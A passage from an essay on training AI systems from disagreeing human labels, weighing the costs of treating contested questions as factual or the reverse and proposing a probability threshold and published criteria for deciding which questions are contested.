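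The later answer is a reasonable default, but the developer should test it. He can return after a few weeks, present the considerations in reverse order, and then show her both original answers. If she again chooses the patient who has waited longer, and stands by that choice after seeing both answers, he has good evidence of what she values. If her answer reverses with the order, she has no settled preference to copy, and the system should leave the decision to her.

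### The costs of misfiling

A developer who sorts questions into factual and contested ones will sometimes misclassify them. If he treats a contested question as factual, he erases a legitimate view. In the data that Muhumuza and colleagues studied, annotators marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some marked exactly the same words. These annotators had probably read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. If two of a post's three annotators called it hateful, a majority vote would discard the third's judgment as though she had misread the post.

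Treating an error as a contested question keeps a false answer as one perspective among several. The 2025 competition used the VariErr labels from before the annotators reviewed them, including the label from the annotator who had misread the passage about newspaper inserts. Teams therefore earned credit for predicting mistakes as well as real differences of interpretation.

The second mistake does more harm when people rely on the answer to be true. If many people believe that antibiotics cure colds, a health service that presents this as a reasonable view could lead them to take drugs that won't help. The first mistake does more harm when a system moderates a community's speech or advises someone on how to live, because the system would impose one group's standard on everyone. Keeping errors does little harm in a system that simulates a survey, since it is supposed to reproduce what people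 say, including their mistakes.

A developer can weigh these costs even when he doesn't know which kind of question he has. Let P be the probability that the question has a right answer, C<sub>keep</sub> the cost of preserving a falsehood, and C<sub>erase</sub> the cost of erasing a legitimate view. He should treat the question as factual if

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{erase}}}{C_{\text{erase}}+C_{\text{keep}}}$$

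In the earlier invented example, when people changed their answers but did not disown the quick one, there was a 62% chance that the question had a right answer. If preserving a falsehood is nine times as bad as erasing a view, as it might be for the health service, the developer should look for a right answer whenever that chance is above 10%, so he should look for one here. If erasing a view is twice as bad as preserving a falsehood, the threshold rises to 67%, and he should treat the question as contested. He can correct either choice later only if he has kept every label, not just the majority's.

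### Who decides what is contested?

Somebody still has to decide which questions are contested, and people will disagree about that too. Someone who thinks eating meat is as plainly wrong as slavery will object if a system presents the opposite view as reasonable, and someone who doubts that vaccines are safe will object if it treats their safety as settled. Developers can't avoid the problem by not classifying questions, because training on one label per question treats every question as having one answer.

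One response is to publish the criteria for judging answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree. A developer could poll people and set a minimum level of support, or choose which answers to exclude.

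Publishing these criteria lets critics find faults in them, and a serious one is that they rely on popularity. Most people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, so popular support could make 10 cents at least "reasonable", and perhaps even "correct" alongside the right answer, 5 cents. Criteria based on popularity also reward anyone who can manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies did about smoking and cancer. It would be better to ask first whether a known fact, calculation or agreed rule settles the question, and to consult a poll only if none of these does.

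The developer can also let people appeal when he overrules their labels, since they may know a fact or an interpretation that he missed. But well-organised groups will appeal more often than others, and whoever hears the appeals will need criteria too. Appeals should therefore be decided on new evidence or arguments, not on how many people complain. This would correct some mistakes, but it wouldn't satisfy the man who objects to meat, since he and the developer may already know the same arguments.

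The remaining reply is to act on a probability instead of a final classification. A system can present the answers with the evidence and support for each. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for false balance, although they note that the language models of the time were bad at expressing certainty. People can dispute the probabilities and, even more easily, the costs in the formula above, which are value judgments. But they may not need to agree on the numbers. If one reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a health question has a right answer and another thinks there is an 80% chance, both estimates are well above the 10% threshold, so both reviewers should tell the developer to look for the answer.
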